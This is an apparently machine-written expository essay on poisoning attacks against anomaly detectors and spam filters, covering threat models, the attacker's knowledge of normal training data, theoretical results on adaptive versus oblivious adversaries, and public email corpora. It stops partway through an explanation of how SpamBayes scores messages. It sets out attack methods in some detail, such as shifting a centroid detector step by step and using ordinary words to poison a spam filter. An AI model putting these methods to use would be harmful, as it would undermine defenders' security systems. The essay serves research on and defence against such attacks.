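# What an attacker can know about the normal data behind an anomaly detector

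## Anomaly detectors, poisoned training data and threat models

An anomaly detector is a program that finds the items in a stream of data that do not fit with the rest. It learns from examples, forming a summary of what they have in common, and then flags new items that fall too far from that summary. It does not need a description of an attack or a fault, which makes it attractive in computer security, where the next attack may be one that no one has seen before. Engineers have also used anomaly detectors on wireless sensor networks and on vibration readings from jet engines.

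A detector that learns what is normal from examples will learn the wrong thing if the examples are wrong, and in many deployments outsiders supply some of them. Poisoning means adding or altering training examples to make a detector learn the wrong thing. What a poisoner decides to send depends on how much they know about the normal data, meaning the legitimate examples that the detector should accept.

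### An average and a threshold

One of the simplest detectors in wide use is the centroid detector, which Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, chose for a full security analysis. Each training example becomes a list of numbers, and so a point in space. Training consists of averaging the $n$ points:

$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i$$

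The detector then flags a new point $\mathbf{x}$ if its distance from the average, $\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c}\|$, exceeds a threshold $r$, so the points it treats as normal form a ball of radius $r$ around $\mathbf{c}$. (Kernel functions, a standard way to measure distances in a transformed space, let the same method produce much more irregular regions.) A detector could instead estimate how probable every possible input is and flag the improbable ones, but with many features that takes a great deal of data. Detection only requires determining whether a given point lies in a sparsely populated area, which the ball approximates with less data.

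Operators retrain anomaly detectors because normal data changes. Network traffic varies with the time of day, and the requests that programs make to an operating system depend on which programs are running. Some operators retrain after every new data point, the extreme case, and no one checks the incoming data by hand. Poisoning would be difficult if operators trained the detector only once, on data they had checked. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that signals in industrial plants also drift, so operators often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while operators collect this data can train the detector to overlook the real attack later.

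For example, suppose an attacker wants the centroid detector to accept a malicious input $\mathbf{A}$ that lies outside the ball. They can send new inputs but cannot edit the stored data. Sending $\mathbf{A}$ itself achieves nothing if the system discards whatever it flags. Instead, they send a point on the line from $\mathbf{c}$ to $\mathbf{A}$, at distance $r$ from $\mathbf{c}$, which is just close enough to pass. The system retrains on this point, which shifts the average, and therefore the ball, slightly towards $\mathbf{A}$. The attacker can then send a point slightly closer to $\mathbf{A}$, and repeat this until the ball covers $\mathbf{A}$.

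The number of points the attacker needs depends on how the detector discards old points. Suppose a detector has a fixed memory of $n = 1{,}000$ points and uses the simplest updating rule, under which each poisoned point moves the centre by $r/n$. The attacker then needs 1,000 points to move the centre a distance $r$, and 5,000 to move it $5r$. If the detector never discards old points, each new point counts for less than the one before, and the same distances take roughly 1,700 and 147,000 points. Nelson and Joseph had found in 2006 that the number of points grows exponentially with distance, a result Kloft and Laskov describe as surprisingly optimistic. However, a detector that keeps every point also adapts less and less to legitimate change. These counts assume that every new point comes from the attacker. Real attackers share the channel with legitimate users, whose data pulls the average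 back, and Kloft and Laskov prove that suitable limits on the attacker's share of the traffic also limit how far the centre can move.

The attacker needs to know $\mathbf{c}$ and $r$, which both come from the normal data. An attacker with a poor estimate of $\mathbf{c}$ pushes partly in the wrong direction. If the attacker overestimates $r$, the detector rejects the points they send, and if they underestimate it, they take smaller steps than necessary.

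### The detector as target and as filter

So far the anomaly detector has been the system under attack, but it can also be used to filter another model's training data. For example, a company that trains an image classifier on pictures from the web might first run an outlier detector over them and discard the outliers. Removing suspicious examples before training is called data sanitization. According to NIST, it is based on the premise that poisoned examples typically differ from regular ones.

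An attacker who knows about the filter can try to make poisoned examples that damage the model but look ordinary to the filter. These aims conflict. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a survey of defences by Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), stresses that a stronger attack may also be easier to detect, which experiments miss if they measure only the damage. To make the examples look ordinary, the attacker needs some idea of what normal data looks like, so this knowledge helps against the filter as well as against a detector that is itself the target.

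The filter also needs data from which to learn what is normal. Some studies assume that the initial training set is clean and that the attacker contaminates it later, so the defender can compare new data with old. In the harder case, which Miller and colleagues call "embedded" poisoning, the malicious examples may have been present from the start, and the defender has no time stamps or records of origin to help pick out a clean subset. An early sanitization method by Cretu and colleagues used anomaly detection to clean an anomaly detector's training data. They trained many models on different slices of unlabelled network traffic, used a majority vote to decide which packets looked abnormal, and trained the detector on the rest.

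Spam filters are two-class classifiers, not strictly anomaly detectors. They learn to separate spam from legitimate mail using labelled examples of both, and they do not label a message spam merely because it is strange. SpamBayes, the filter that researchers have attacked most thoroughly, scores each word by how often it has occurred in each kind of mail, combines the scores of the words in a message, and compares the total with two thresholds to label the message spam, legitimate or unsure. Like anomaly detectors, though, spam filters learn what normal data looks like, in this case legitimate mail. An attacker who wants to corrupt that part of what the filter learns has to know or guess which words the victim's correspondents use. The problems are similar enough that the evidence from spam filters, of which there is a good deal, is relevant to anomaly detectors too.

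One important difference is that a two-class filter needs labels, which the attacker seldom controls. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues judged it unrealistic that users of a personal spam filter would mark spam as legitimate, so they limited their SpamBayes attacks to messages that enter training as spam. Their other target, an anomaly detector for a backbone network, used no labels, so traffic that the attacker added could enter the training set as normal.

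### Kinds of attack

The standard vocabulary for these attacks comes from *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which classifies them along three axes. The first axis, influence, distinguishes "causative" from "exploratory" attacks. A causative attack, also called poisoning, changes what the system learns by manipulating its training data. An exploratory attack exploits the system without affecting its training. The main exploratory attack is evasion, in which the attacker shapes an input so that a trained detector accepts it.

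The second axis is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets malicious inputs accepted (false negatives). An availability attack gets legitimate inputs rejected (false positives), until the system is useless and its owner perhaps switches it off. The third axis is specificity. A targeted attack concerns one particular input, such as a single message, while an indiscriminate attack can use any input from a broad class. Barreno and colleagues treat specificity as a spectrum. The three axes are independent, so there are eight combinations. Barreno and colleagues illustrate the first two axes with attacks on a spam filter.

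| | Integrity: malicious input gets in | Availability: legitimate input stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Causative (poisoning) | Send harmless messages containing the words of a future spam campaign, so that the retrained filter passes the campaign | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
| Exploratory (including evasion) | Disguise a spam message until the existing filter passes it | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury their inbox |

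Barreno and colleagues give a toy example for the top left cell. A spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and beforehand sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The second message is not a sales pitch, but a filter that only checks which words appear can't distinguish it from the first. If the filter trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, the pitch gets through. The filter must retrain before the campaign begins, and words that strongly indicate spam are harder to make look legitimate.

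Knowledge of normal data matters most directly in the top right cell. The attacker wants the filter to associate ordinary words with spam, so they must know which words are ordinary. They put those words into messages that the filter will learn as spam, which makes it more likely to classify legitimate mail as spam. An evader can add the same words to a spam message to help it past a filter that has already been trained.

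Later authors do not all use these terms in the same way. Huang and colleagues count any attack that causes a large number of errors, including false negatives, as an availability attack, and they add privacy violations as a further kind of harm. Kloft and Laskov class the centroid attack as an integrity attack because it ends with the detector accepting something malicious, but NIST lists it under availability. NIST also puts the attack on industrial detectors there, even though it results in real attacks going unnoticed. This is apparently because NIST uses "availability" for poisoning that degrades a model overall and "integrity" for poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs, which merges the second of the 2010 axes into the third. The older usage is clearer for anomaly detectors because it distinguishes letting an intruder in from shutting a customer out, however many inputs are involved.

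### Goal, capability and knowledge

A claim that a detector "resists poisoning" means little without a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, can do and knows.

The taxonomy mostly covers the attacker's goal. A poisoner's capability is how much of the training data they can influence and in what way. Huang and colleagues distinguish two patterns. In an insertion model, the attacker adds a limited number of examples but writes them freely, as a spammer does. Even a spammer lacks complete control, because mail servers add information to the message and the spammer cannot fully determine its route or arrival time. In an alteration model, the attacker can change many or all of the examples, but each only to a limited degree. This model fitted their backbone network, where each training example recorded the traffic on 54 links during one interval. An attacker could add traffic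 to an interval, up to the physical capacity of the links, but could not remove or delay other people's traffic.

Huang and colleagues describe what an attacker may know about the learning algorithm, the features (the measurements that turn a raw email or packet into numbers) and the data. This knowledge ranges from a rough idea of what normal examples look like to possession of the trained detector itself.

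Knowledge of the normal data is distinct from the ability to change the training set, although one foothold sometimes provides both. An intruder on a network router, for example, can watch the traffic passing through and add to it. A spammer, however, can put messages into a stranger's training set without having read any of the stranger's emails. Someone who can read all the traffic to a server, but whose own traffic never reaches the training set, knows a great deal about normality but cannot poison anything. Kloft and Laskov assume an attacker who can read everything and append new data, but has no permission to rewrite what is already stored. They think this is natural for web applications, where the data on the server may be secure although anyone can send requests to it. Restricting who may contribute examples reduces an attacker's ability to change the training set but not their knowledge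 of the normal data, and encrypting the traffic does roughly the reverse.

Experiments add a complication because the researcher plays both attacker and defender. The training set, the detector and the attack code are all on the same computer, and information can leak unintentionally from one side to the other. Miller and colleagues therefore ask researchers to compartmentalize what they know and to state the defender's assumptions as explicitly as the attacker's.

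### Is training data a design or a key?

Computer security has an old rule about what to assume an attacker knows. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers, one of which was that a cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A cipher's design will leak because many people handle it, and it is expensive to replace. The key is small, and its owner can change it quickly if it leaks.

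Part of this applies easily to machine learning. Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They are nearly as cautious about features, because many tasks use well-known ones and an attacker can often approximate the rest. Researchers disagree about training data. Huang and colleagues think it is more reasonable to assume some secrecy for it, since organizations often protect user data for other reasons. Barreno and colleagues are more doubtful, because training data has to represent the world fairly, which is hard to reconcile with keeping every aspect of it secret. They expect the attacker to have at least partial information about its distribution in most situations.

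Kloft and Laskov go furthest, arguing that the attacker should be credited with precise knowledge of the trained model at all times. They grant that training data is generally harder to obtain than the algorithm, but consider anomaly detection an exception because an attacker who listens in on the protected application will collect approximately the same innocuous data that the detector trained on. Assuming precise knowledge is sensible for a worst-case proof, but listening in is not enough to provide it, and some applications are much easier to listen to than others.

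Training data resembles a cryptographic key in some respects. It differs from one deployment to the next, the owner need not publish it, and an outsider cannot guess its exact contents. But a good key is random, so seeing other people's keys does not help anyone guess it, whereas one office's mail has a lot in common with another's. The owner also cannot replace training data as they would a key. After a leak, a company can retrain its filter on next month's mail, but that mail will look much like this month's.

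## Degrees of knowledge: the distribution, the sample and the trained detector

An attacker can know several different things about normal data, and some are much easier to obtain than others. Comparing the training data to a cryptographic key hides these differences, because it treats the data as a single secret. Against the centroid detector, the attacker needed only the centre $\mathbf{c}$ and the radius $r$. An attacker might obtain both without seeing any training examples, or might read thousands of similar examples and still have both values slightly wrong.

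### What there is to know

The training distribution is the process that generates normal data, described by how probable each kind of example is. Neither the attacker nor the defender knows it exactly, so both estimate it from examples and from general knowledge, such as how people write email. The training sample is the set of examples that the defender collected. Unless the defender trained on public data, an attacker has to copy the sample from the defender or record the same source over the same period. An attacker who has the sample can estimate the distribution as well as the defender can. Knowing the distribution would not reveal the sample, just as knowing that a die is fair does not reveal its past rolls.

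An attacker who has the sample and knows the features and the algorithm can compute the trained parameters by running the training. If training involves random choices, the resulting detector will be similar but not identical. An attacker who has only the parameters cannot work out the sample from them, because countless sets of points have the same average.

An attacker can also learn the parameters without any of the data by probing the detector. Suppose they can submit any combination of feature values to the centroid detector and see whether it raises an alarm. They start with one accepted point and one rejected point, test the midpoint, keep the half of the line on which the verdict changes, and repeat. After 20 tests they have located the boundary to within a millionth of the original distance. With 100 features, 101 boundary points are generally enough to determine a sphere, so about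 2,000 queries give the attacker both $\mathbf{c}$ and $r$, provided the detector does not retrain in the meantime. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how attackers can use the answers to well-chosen queries to refine a substitute for a more complicated model.

A sanitization filter also has thresholds. If the defender computes a threshold from the training sample, for instance as the distance within which 99% of examples fall, an attacker who has the sample and knows the rule can compute it too. If an operator chose the threshold by hand, the attacker cannot compute it from the sample. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) considers a defender who discards training points that lie too far from their nearest neighbour. The attacker guesses the cut-off, sets a stricter limit for themselves, and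 searches for the most damaging point within that limit. Guessing too high or too low has the same drawbacks as misjudging $r$ in the attack on the centroid detector.

The defender may have trusted data, which it has reason to believe no attacker has touched. If this data is stored separately from the training sample, an attacker who steals the training sample does not get the trusted data. An attacker who knows the distribution can predict roughly what the trusted data looks like, but not the exact result of a check that uses it.

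Neither the attacker nor the defender has the future test inputs yet. An availability attack on a spam filter succeeds if the filter blocks next month's mail. If examples are independent, an attacker who already knows the distribution learns nothing more about that mail by reading last month's. In a targeted attack, however, the attacker may already know the one input that matters, because they intend to send it themselves.

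### The standard notation

Researchers usually write these assumptions as a list. For Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, the attacker's knowledge has four components:

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{M}, \mathbf{w})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training sample, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of features, $\mathcal{M}$ the learning algorithm (including the quantity it minimises) and $\mathbf{w}$ the trained parameters. The full-knowledge attacker, whom this literature calls a perfect-knowledge attacker, has all four. A hat marks a component that the attacker can only estimate or replace, which gives two standard cases of limited knowledge:

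$$\theta_{\text{substitute data}} = (\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{M}, \hat{\mathbf{w}}) \qquad \theta_{\text{substitute learner}} = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{\mathcal{M}}, \hat{\mathbf{w}})$$

In the first case, the attacker lacks only the training sample. They must therefore estimate the parameters by training on substitute data, so $\mathbf{w}$ is also written with a hat. In the second case, they have the real data, perhaps because it is public, but do not know the algorithm and train another model instead. This case also covers attackers who know the algorithm but find the best attack against it too hard to compute.

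The substitute data has two uses in such an attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues split it into two parts, $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{tr}}$ and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{val}}$, and have the attacker choose poisoned examples $\mathcal{D}_c$ to solve

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_c}\; L(\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{val}}, \hat{\mathbf{w}}) \quad \text{where } \hat{\mathbf{w}} \text{ results from training on } \hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{tr}} \cup \mathcal{D}_c$$

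The attacker trains a model on the first part of the substitute data plus the poison, then measures its error $L$ on the second part, which contains no poison. The first part stands in for the defender's training sample and the second for future test inputs. If the substitute data is poor, the attacker can misjudge what the detector will learn and how much harm that will do.

The labels mean different things in different papers. Biggio and Roli's attacker with a substitute learner also has only substitute data, $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{\mathcal{M}}, \hat{\mathbf{w}})$, and so knows considerably less than the attacker with the same label in the 2017 paper by Muñoz-González and colleagues. Biggio and Roli also add a "zero-knowledge" case, in which all four components have hats, but they point out that even this attacker knows something. An attacker who knows that a network distinguishes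 between kinds of animals also knows that its training data consisted of animal pictures, and an attacker needs some idea of which changes to an input might affect the features to learn anything from queries.

The hat in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ also doesn't indicate how good the estimate is. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) allows for partial access to the real training data and describes substitute data as "ideally" drawn from the same underlying process. The same symbol can therefore stand for a recording of the victim's own network made a week later or for a public dataset from another country. The notation also has no separate symbol for a filter's thresholds or for trusted data, so a paper can assume a full-knowledge attacker without making clear whether that attacker knows about the filter.

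### The FAIL model

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed a finer description because they found that papers often left some of their assumptions about the attacker unstated. FAIL stands for features, algorithms, instances and leverage:

- **Features:** which of the features the attacker can read.
- **Algorithms:** which learning algorithm the attacker uses to craft the poison, and how close it is to the victim's. Knowledge of the trained parameters belongs here too.
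- **Instances:** which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which of the features the attacker can change.

The first three dimensions concern knowledge and leverage concerns capability, and all four can vary by degrees. For example, a commercial malware detector might use a publicly known architecture, private data from customers' machines, and a mixture of known features (the system calls a program makes) and undisclosed ones (a reputation score for the file). An attacker would know the algorithm, have few or none of the instances, and know some of the features. They could also change only some of the features if, say, other people's reports determine the reputation score.

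The dimensions are not independent. Suciu and colleagues note that some features, such as rare words, come from the training examples. If a text filter builds its vocabulary from its training mail, an unusual surname in that mail becomes a feature, and an attacker without the mail may not know the feature exists. The hat notation hides this dependence whenever it combines $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ with a fully known $\mathcal{X}$.

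Suciu and colleagues also explain how missing instances can lead an attacker to overestimate how well an attack will work. Substitute data may have gaps where the real training sample has examples. Poison placed in such a gap has a large effect on the attacker's own model but a smaller one on the real model, where legitimate data counteracts it.

### What a batch of similar data reveals

How far does substitute data get the attacker? A simple calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose the attacker collects $m$ independent examples from the training distribution, whose true mean is $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and averages them to get $\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}$. The variance of an average of $m$ independent values is the variance of one value divided by $m$. Adding this up over all the features gives the expected squared distance between the estimate and the truth:

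$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2 = \frac{V}{m}$$

where $V$ is the total variance, the sum of the variances of the features. If the examples come from a different source, whose mean differs from $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ by a vector $\mathbf{b}$, the expression becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2 = \frac{V'}{m} + \|\mathbf{b}\|^2$$

where $V'$ is the total variance of the other source. The first term shrinks as the attacker collects more data, but the second does not.

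With 100 independent features, each with variance 1, $V = 100$ and a typical normal example lies about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ from the centre. With $m = 100$ examples the attacker's estimate is off by about 1, and with 10,000 it is off by about 0.1. This agrees with the general rule in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) that learning the mean of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with $k$ such features to within $\alpha$ takes on the order of $k/\alpha^2$ samples. If the attacker's source differs from the victim's by half a standard deviation in four of the 100 features, the squared bias is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$. Even unlimited data from that source would then leave an error of about 1, the same as 100 examples from the victim's source.

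An error of 1 in the attacker's estimate of the centre would do little to stop the attack on the centroid detector. Suppose $r = 12$ and the attacker knows it. If they place a point at distance 11 from their estimated centre instead of 12, it is certain to fall inside the real ball, and it moves the centre at least five sixths as far towards the target as a perfectly placed point would.

The defender's centre $\mathbf{c}$ is also an average of a finite sample, so it differs from $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. With $n = 1{,}000$ training examples, the typical gap is $\sqrt{100/1000} \approx 0.32$. An attacker who knew the distribution perfectly but had never seen the training sample would misplace the centre by this much, about 3% of the distance from the centre to a typical example. In this illustration, knowing the sample as well would help the attacker very little.

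Rare features are harder to learn. If a feature, such as a particular word, appears in a fraction $q$ of normal examples, the probability that it appears in none of the attacker's $m$ examples is $(1-q)^m$:

| The feature appears in | Missed by 100 examples | Missed by 1,000 | Missed by 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 example in 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
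| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a feature appears in a fraction $q$ of normal examples, an attacker needs about $3/q$ examples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They soon see the common features but keep finding new rare ones as they collect more examples. An attacker can estimate the average accurately and still not know about most of the rare features, because features that are nearly always absent contribute little to the total variance. How much this matters depends on whether the detector and the attack rely on the average or on individual features.

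These figures are only an illustration. Real examples are seldom independent. For instance, an attacker learns much less from a hundred messages in one email thread than from a hundred in different threads. Real features are also correlated, and many detectors do not use a mean.

### Knowing the distribution but not the sample

Theorists have studied one of these comparisons in detail, between an attacker who knows only the distribution and one who also sees the sample. The first, called an oblivious adversary, must decide how to corrupt the data before the defender draws the sample, while the second, called an adaptive adversary, can decide after seeing it. Both know the learning algorithm and the exact training distribution, so comparing them shows how much an attacker gains from seeing the sample. Even the oblivious adversary is better informed than almost any real outsider.

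In some cases an attacker can control an algorithm's output only by seeing the sample. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that takes a series of fair coin tosses and outputs 1 if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. When the sample is large, an oblivious adversary, who doesn't see it, can hardly change the probability that the algorithm outputs 1. An adaptive adversary who is allowed to add tosses can guarantee a 1 by counting the heads and adding at most 99 more.

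This algorithm is artificially fragile, and Blanc and colleagues asked whether a defender can always find another that does as well against the adaptive adversary as the original does against the oblivious one. They proved that the defender can in two cases. The first is that of statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, each accurate to within some tolerance, and never individual examples. Here the original algorithm already suffices, provided the sample is large enough and the averages are rounded to the tolerance. The average of a large sample is close to its expected value, so an adversary who sees the sample learns little that they could not have predicted. The main condition is that any mixture of two permitted corruptions must also be permitted, which holds for all the standard models.

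The second case covers every algorithm but only the insertion model of poisoning, in which the adversary can only add examples. The oblivious version replaces the distribution $P$ with a mixture $(1-\eta)P + \eta E$, where the adversary chooses $E$ and $\eta$ is the adversary's share of the data. The adaptive version lets the adversary read the clean sample and then add examples until they make up a share $\eta$ of the data. Here the defender does need to change the algorithm, by collecting more data than the algorithm requires and running it on a random subset.

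### Random subsampling

In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) extended the result to all algorithms and to every kind of corruption that fits a general scheme. The scheme assigns a cost, possibly infinite, to changing any one example into any other, and limits the adversary's average cost per example. It covers adding, deleting and replacing examples, and changing only their labels.

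Suppose an algorithm uses $n$ examples. The defender instead collects $N$ examples, which the adaptive adversary may inspect and corrupt within the budget. The defender then picks $n$ of these uniformly at random, without replacement, and runs the original algorithm on them. The theorem concerns the highest probability with which each adversary can bring about any given outcome. For the adaptive adversary facing the subsampled algorithm and the oblivious adversary facing the original one, these probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$, provided that

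$$N = O\!\left(\frac{n^4 (\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of options the adversary has for any one example. If they can only keep or delete it, $d = 2$. If they can replace it with anything, $d$ is the number of possible examples, and $\ln d$ is roughly proportional to the length of an example in bits.

Subsampling works because the adversary does not know which examples the defender will use. In the coin example, the adversary can fix the number of heads among all $N$ tosses, but not among the $n$ that the algorithm will count.

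The proof is less straightforward, because an oblivious adversary cannot always imitate an adaptive one directly. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and the adversary may change half of them. An adaptive adversary can make the whole sample heads or tails, whichever takes fewer changes. Any two tosses the defender then picks will match, and they are equally likely to be two heads or two tails. No single distribution of independent tosses can produce this result. But an oblivious adversary could get the same effect by tossing a private coin before committing to "always heads" or "always tails".

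Blanc and Valiant prove that, after subsampling, a randomised plan of this kind can always approximate the adaptive adversary. They split the adaptive adversary's behaviour into cases by the values of a small random set of the corrupted examples. Within a typical case, the examples the defender picks are almost independent and follow a distribution close to one the oblivious adversary could have chosen. A randomised plan is an average over fixed plans, so at least one fixed plan must do as well as the average.

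Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset private does not make it much more robust than publishing it. That is a fair reading of their theorem, but its guarantee can require a very large dataset. For $n = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 2$, the formula gives about $5 \times 10^{15}$ examples, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. The true requirement may be far lower, but Blanc and Valiant also show that for some tasks the defender needs polynomially more data against an adaptive adversary, whatever algorithm they use. A defender who trains on all the data they have, as most do, gets no guarantee from the theorem. The theorem also does not directly cover a detector that retrains repeatedly while the attacker watches, because the definitions describe a single sample that the adversary corrupts once.

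### When the sample is worth hiding

With a fixed amount of data and an ordinary algorithm, hiding the sample from the attacker can help the defender. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proves this for LASSO, a regression method that selects a few relevant features by setting most coefficients to zero. The paper compares two adversaries who know the distribution completely and win by changing which features LASSO selects. The only difference is that one submits the poison before the defender draws the sample, while the other sees the sample first. For suitable Gaussian data, the adversary who sees the sample is provably stronger.

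Deng and colleagues deny that a defence based on this gap would be security through obscurity. The attacker knows the algorithm and the distribution, and lacks only the random outcome of the sampling, which plays the same role as secret randomness in cryptography. This answers part of the objection to treating training data as a key, because the part that others can reconstruct from similar data is the distribution, which this defence does not need to hide. However, Blanc and colleagues point out that, by their own theorem, LASSO with random subsampling would also succeed in this example against the adversary who sees the sample. The defender can therefore either hide the sample or collect a much larger one.

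Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, constructed a family of distributions that a defender can learn when an oblivious adversary adds examples, but not when an adaptive adversary does, no matter how large the sample is. This does not contradict the equivalence theorem, because their examples can take unlimited possible values, which makes $d$ infinite. They describe the problem as somewhat contrived, and data that a computer stores in a fixed number of bits has a finite $d$.

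For simpler tasks, the gap between adaptive and oblivious adversaries can almost disappear. In binary hypothesis testing, the defender has to decide which of two known distributions produced the data. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, showed that an adaptive adversary is about as powerful as an oblivious one that controls a slightly larger share of the data. But they also found that a slightly larger share can sometimes raise the number of examples the defender needs by a polynomial factor.

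Canonne and colleagues found two closely related tasks that differ in this respect. The first is to estimate the mean of a Gaussian distribution, the robust counterpart of the centroid detector's averaging of its training data. The best method needs about the same number of examples against either adversary. The second is to test whether the mean is zero or at least some distance from it. When the number of features is very large, the best test needs about $1/\varepsilon$ times as many examples against an adaptive adversary, where $\varepsilon$ is now the corrupted share of the sample. If the adversary controls 1% of the data, that is roughly a hundredfold difference, ignoring logarithmic factors. Canonne and colleagues therefore suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence against poisoning. But the test that benefits from secrecy takes impractically long to run,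 and they give strong evidence that no efficient test can do the same.

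## Email: public corpora and the vocabulary of legitimate mail

A spammer knows far less about normal data than even the weaker attacker in the theoretical comparisons, who knows the training distribution exactly. Hardly anyone publishes their mail, so a spammer has to infer what a stranger's legitimate mail looks like from a few old collections, from other kinds of writing, or by guessing. Researchers can measure how much each of these helps an attacker by testing simple spam filters, which mostly learn which words occur in normal mail and how often.

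### Whose mail is public

The best-known public collection of office mail comes from Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. A federal regulator released the messages while investigating the company. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, counted 619,446 messages from 158 users, or 200,399 after they removed computer-generated folders full of duplicates. According to the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015), the users were mostly senior managers. The collection is also repetitive. Klimt and Yang found that 62% of the cleaned messages belonged to threads, and that the largest thread consisted of 1,124 nearly identical messages demanding that Ken Lay, the company's chairman, donate the proceeds of his share sales.

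*TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) describes a test set of spam and legitimate mail built for a competition at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Cormack and Lynam started with about 43,000 Enron messages that had more or less complete headers, and added about 50,000 spam messages from 2005. They altered the spam's headers so that it seemed to have reached Enron's server between the summers of 2001 and 2002. They also replaced the recipients' names with those of Enron employees. Otherwise, a filter could have learned to treat any message containing an Enron name as legitimate. The University of Waterloo's *About the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus* gives the final count as 92,189 messages, of which 39,399 are legitimate. Downloaders must first accept the university's *Agreement for use of the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus*, which limits them to research and development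 but probably would not stop a criminal.

The open-source filter SpamAssassin has a smaller public corpus of 6,047 messages, 4,150 of them legitimate (SpamAssassin, 2002). The legitimate messages came from public forums, news sites' newsletters and one developer's correspondence with people who knew he might publish it, so most of the writers expected strangers to read their words. Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* contains every message that one mail server received over three months.

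An attacker can also use text that is not email, such as a dictionary or postings to Usenet, a network of public discussion groups that predates the web.

| Source | Legitimate messages or words | Whose language | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron mail, cleaned | 200,399 messages (including some spam) | Mostly senior managers at one company | Around 2001 |
| TREC 2005 | 39,399 messages | The same company | 2001–2002 |
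| SpamAssassin | 4,150 messages | Public forums, newsletters, one developer | Assembled 2002–2003 |
| TREC 2007 | 25,220 messages | Users of one mail server | April–July 2007 |
| Usenet word list | 90,000 words | People posting in public groups | 2005–2007 |
| Aspell dictionary | 98,568 words | Nobody in particular | Not dated |

Cormack and Lynam also tested filters on three private collections, whose owners ran the filters themselves to keep the mail private. One owner had received 6,231 legitimate messages, 48% of them from four mailing lists and 12% from three frequent correspondents. If those lists were open to anyone, an attacker who subscribed could have read almost half of this person's legitimate mail as it arrived. List mail is also fairly predictable. The SpamAssassin project advises people who assemble test mail to leave out discussion lists, partly because the messages tend to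 be too similar. Knowing which lists such a person reads would probably help an attacker more than any public corpus.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues carried out the main study of how much such knowledge helps a poisoner, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They imagined an organisation that retrains SpamBayes periodically, perhaps weekly, on all its users' mail. The attacker, who aims to mount an availability attack, can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the headers. The filter always learns the attacker's messages as spam.

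Stern, Mason and Shepherd had already described a weakness of this kind in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004). A presentation by SpamAssassin (2004) describes the method, in which the attacker uses words that resemble conversational English, in roughly the proportions found in legitimate mail, and makes users train their filters on the result.

The score that SpamBayes gives a word $w$ depends on how common the word is in each kind of training mail. If $q_S$ is the share of spam messages that contain it and $q_H$ the share of legitimate ("ham") messages that do, the score is

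$$P_S(w) = \frac{q_S}{q_S + q_H}$$

A word that occurs only in legitimate mail scores 0, one that occurs only in spam scores 1, and one that is equally common in both scores 0.5. Because a word that has appeared only once or twice is weak evidence, SpamBayes pulls its score towards a default value $x$:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word and $s$ sets the strength of the pull.

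To classify a message, the filter takes up to 150 words whose scores lie furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores using a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent significance tests:

$$I = \frac{1 + H - S}{2}, \qquad H = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w}\log f(w)\Big)$$

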